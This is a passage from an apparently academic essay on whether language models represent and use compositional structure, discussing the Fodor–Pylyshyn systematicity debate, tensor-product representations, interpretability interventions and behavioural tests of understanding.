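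Tensor products work in a similar way. In the earlier example, the table for "The spy helped the poet" was 4 3 / 3 1. The vector for "spy", [1, 2], is not a row or column of that table, but unbinding recovers it exactly. The vector for "poet", [3, 1], is a column only because of the role vectors chosen for the example.

Van Gelder argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked this class of representations. He also conceded that a representation with recoverable parts explains nothing unless the network has processes that respond to those parts, and that researchers had scarcely begun to build them. The edits by McCoy and colleagues provide evidence that training can produce such processes. When an edit moved a clause to a different noun, GPT-OSS usually changed the verb to match. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer with no built-in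 symbolic operations learned to track the values of variables, using its hidden states as addressable memory.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, rejected Smolensky's solution. They accepted that he could wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" whenever it can represent "b loves a", but argued that he could just as easily wire one that pairs the ability to represent "a loves b" with some unrelated ability instead. A Classical system can't be built that way, they argued, so only the Classical theory explains why thought is always systematic. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replied that the term "connectionist architecture" is too vague to guarantee anything, but that Smolensky's particular architecture guarantees systematicity, because once it has vectors for the people, the relation and the roles,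 the same multiplication and addition produce both thoughts.

Guarini's reply doesn't carry over to language models, because nobody builds tensor products into them. The formula describes what training produced in some of them, but training can also produce something else. The recurrent networks of Loula and colleagues learned "around left" but failed almost completely on "around right", which is the kind of gap that Fodor and McLaughlin said a network could have. They were right that a network's design doesn't ensure systematicity. But researchers can still test whether a particular trained model is systematic, whatever other networks of the same design might have learned.

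It is harder to say whether GPT-OSS merely implements a symbol system. Guarini's standard requires the higher-level description to be complete and precise, as a Pascal program is for the machine code that carries it out. McCoy and colleagues' formula doesn't meet this standard, because some edits failed and because it describes the representations but not the steps that turn them into an answer. A complete symbolic description may exist, but the evidence so far supports only an approximate one.

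Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, also objected to Smolensky's later claim that the symbolic structure encoded in the vectors explains compositionality "acausally", comparing it to the offer of a free lunch. If only the numbers in the vectors cause anything, it is unclear what the structure adds. Intervention experiments partly answer this. McCoy and colleagues computed their edits from the structure and correctly predicted most of the resulting outputs, so the structure can at least be used to identify which changes to the numbers matter. According to a post on the blog The Brains, *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky recalled that his exchange with Fodor and his co-authors ended with neither side persuaded.

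### Symbols, networks and levels of description

Millière's position is close to van Gelder's. The announcement of a talk he gave at the Australian National University summarises his hypothesis that language models combine vectors through "fuzzy variable binding", which attention makes possible. On this view, Classical systems are not the only systematic ones, and a network can learn from data to behave systematically. A fuzzy form of binding would fit the mixed results for relative clauses, where some edits depended partly on a word's place in the sequence. But it could fit almost any mixture of success and failure unless the hypothesis specifies when binding should fail.

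Griffiths and colleagues think the old debate mixed up two levels of description, which they take from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level is the problem a system has to solve, and the algorithmic level is how the system solves it. English grammar belongs to the computational level. It determines that "the spies who admire the poet" is correct and "the spies who admires the poet" is not, whatever happens inside the speaker. Neural networks belong to the algorithmic level, as accounts of how minds approximate such rules.

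Language models weaken Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from behaviour. They now combine ideas that had probably never appeared together, for example by writing a proof in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. If networks without built-in symbols can do this, people's ability to do it is no longer good evidence that people think in symbols. Symbols still have a role in the explanation, since the networks learned from text and code that people produced using grammar, logic and programming languages. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how closely the networks' internal workings resemble a symbol system, but they expect the answer to lie between exact implementation and no resemblance.

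They also think that networks remain less compositional than people. Their example is that a spelling mistake or a change of capitalisation can lead a model to comply with a dangerous request, although its meaning hasn't changed.

### Grading understanding by mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to replace the yes-or-no question with degrees. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels:

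- Conceptual understanding, in which a model has one internal representation for the many ways a thing can appear.
- State-of-the-world understanding, in which it connects these representations to track particular facts.
- Principled understanding, in which it has a compact mechanism that covers many facts, so it needn't memorise them one by one.

For "The spy helped the clever poet", these could correspond to one representation of "poet" that the model uses wherever the word occurs, a link between "clever" and "poet" in this sentence, and a general procedure that links any adjective to its noun.

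Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the first level is a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or a text that mentioned it, in various languages and under various descriptions. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. Beckmann and Queloz accept that even such a specific feature might merely correlate with the bridge. For them, it counts as a representation only if it also helps cause the model's behaviour and explain the model's success. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form.

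Raising the feature to ten times its normal maximum proves that it can control the output. It is weaker evidence that the feature does so in ordinary use, because that value is far outside the range the model reaches by itself. McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence about ordinary use, since they replace one part of a sentence with another and predict a specific, otherwise ordinary answer.

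A phenomenon called grokking supports the third level. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then abruptly starts to get new ones right after much more training. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, which suggests that a general mechanism has replaced the memorised examples. Beckmann and Queloz think that in language models, general mechanisms exist alongside memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts, so the useful question is which of these produced a given answer.

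The argument depends on how understanding is defined. Someone who believes that understanding requires conscious experience, or contact with the things words refer to, could accept that all the mechanisms exist and still reject the conclusion. No experiment on hidden states could settle the matter under that definition. Defining understanding in terms of connections is more plausible for the narrower topic of how the parts of a text fit together, because those connections are what there is to understand.

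### Correct behaviour and the lookup table

Each of the four claims about "clever" from the beginning can serve as a test of understanding. Correct behaviour on new combinations is the easiest test to apply, and it is how we normally judge other people. Millière describes a clear example by Gulordava and colleagues, who replaced the content words in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. This produced grammatical nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Recurrent networks still chose the right verb form nearly as often as in the original sentences, so they can't have relied on remembering which words go together.

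In a classic thought experiment from 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a gigantic table of inputs and suitable replies. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the machine would seem intelligent although it only looks up replies. If such a machine is possible even in principle, correct behaviour can't be the same thing as understanding.

Behaviour can still be good evidence. If each adjective, noun and verb in "The clever spy helped the loyal poet" can be any of 1,000 words, there are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sentences. A lookup table with ten billion entries would cover one in 100,000 of them and would almost certainly fail on the first sentence drawn at random. A model that passes a large random sample must therefore use some regularity.

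Behaviour is much weaker evidence of which regularity a model uses, because a model can reach the same answer by more than one route, as Llama 3 did. On ordinary text, which repeats common phrases far more often than a random sample would, a model might do quite well with a large store of fragments and a few rules for joining them.

### Decodable parts

Probes can reveal structure that behaviour hides, as they did in the small models that miscounted letters.

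But decodability alone is too weak a test. A parser can work out from a text file containing "The spy helped the clever poet" that "clever" describes the poet, but the file doesn't understand the sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn would agree, because their second condition excludes a system that holds structured expressions but ignores their structure when processing them. Language models can also hold information they hardly use. Llama 3 70B, for example, held information about the coming rhyme at the line break but hardly used it.

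How easily a probe can extract the information matters. The number 1944 encodes its parts perfectly, but a linear probe couldn't find them because factoring isn't a linear operation. If a simple probe passes the usual controls, the information is at least in a form the next layer could easily use.

### Parts that control the output

An intervention rules out both the text file and the unused rhyme. It can also test for generality, which Block's table lacks. Changing one entry in the table alters one reply and leaves all the others the same. When McCoy and colleagues changed a role, the answer changed appropriately across many different sentences.

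Even so, causal control is not enough to show understanding. If someone replaces the A in "A & B" with C on Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine, the machine writes C. Its parts are real and they control its output, but few people would say that a device with a single rule understands what "and" means. The same is true of a program that fills names into a form letter. These devices fall short because they use each part for only one purpose. GPT-OSS does better, since it changed sentences to the passive and to the present tense, although McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each task. The evidence would be stronger if a single edit to the role of "clever" changed the passive sentence, the answer to a question about the poet and the next line of the story.

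A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. If a system has many parallel mechanisms, as Queloz and Beckmann describe, it may still give its old answer after an edit because an untouched mechanism produces it. The answer may also stay the same because researchers edited the wrong place, as they may have done in Mistral-Small-3.2.

### Reporting and revising

A writer who can say which word "clever" describes, and can then move it to the spy and adjust the rest of the sentence, can use the same knowledge for more than one purpose, which the form-letter program cannot do. Revision is the harder half of the test because the writer has to change everything that depends on the altered part and leave the rest alone. A correct report may be only a memorised definition, as in potemkin understanding.

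Fluent speakers use grammar that they can't explain. Most English speakers say "a clever young poet" and not "a young clever poet" without being able to state a rule. If this doesn't show that they lack the structure, a model's poor explanation doesn't show that the model lacks it. Millière reviews two studies that tested language models on the same sentences. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 directly whether the sentences were grammatical, and the models had low accuracy and tended to say yes. Hu and colleagues later compared the probabilities that language models gave to the correct and incorrect versions of a key word. By this measure, the models were almost perfect on most constructions. Answering a direct question about grammar requires knowing what "grammatical" means as well as knowing the grammar.

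A model may correctly report the structure of its text by rereading it, as a linguist would analyze someone else's sentence, so a correct report doesn't show that the model drew on the structure it used while writing. To test this, researchers would have to alter the hidden states behind the written words without changing the words, and see whether the report changes. Lindsey's "bread" experiment did something close to this for a single word.

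### Are human lapses a fair standard?

People also fail tests of structure. "The spy the poet the baker envied helped left" is grammatical, but most readers lose track of it. It means that the baker envied the poet, the poet helped the spy, and the spy left. This construction is called centre embedding. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it was the exception on which models did poorly, and people scored near chance on it too. Millière puts individual human agreement at an estimated 88.6 per cent on BLiMP, a large test of judging which of two similar sentences is acceptable. Griffiths and colleagues add that both people and models judge arguments less accurately when the conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

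Linguists usually explain the trouble with centre embedding by separating competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. It is fair to apply the same distinction to models, but it needs limits, or it will excuse every failure. If memory is the problem, errors should become more frequent as sentences get longer or more deeply nested, and written notes should help. Memory limits don't explain why Loula and colleagues' networks failed on "walk around right", which is no longer than "walk around left", a phrase they handled well, so that failure shows a missing rule.

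Miscounting letters is weak evidence about whether a model grasps phrases or clauses, because a reader sees the letters of "strawberry" and a model doesn't. Griffiths and colleagues call for "species-fair" comparisons, which test people and machines under roughly similar conditions. A fairer human counterpart here would be someone who speaks English but has never learned to read. Such a person might not know how many r's "strawberry" contains but still understand the word and the sentences that contain it.

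A wrong letter count is still good evidence about how well a model handles letters, since a user who needs a correct count gets a wrong one whatever the cause. Tokenization is also a weaker explanation when the model can write the letters out first and still miscounts them.

Human scores are useful as a standard only if someone has measured them, and neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Willkomm and colleagues did. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing kinds of error, response times and explicit explanations as well as accuracy. Two systems that score 80 per cent may fail on different sentences, and the pattern of failures can show whether each is losing track of a long structure or never had the structure.
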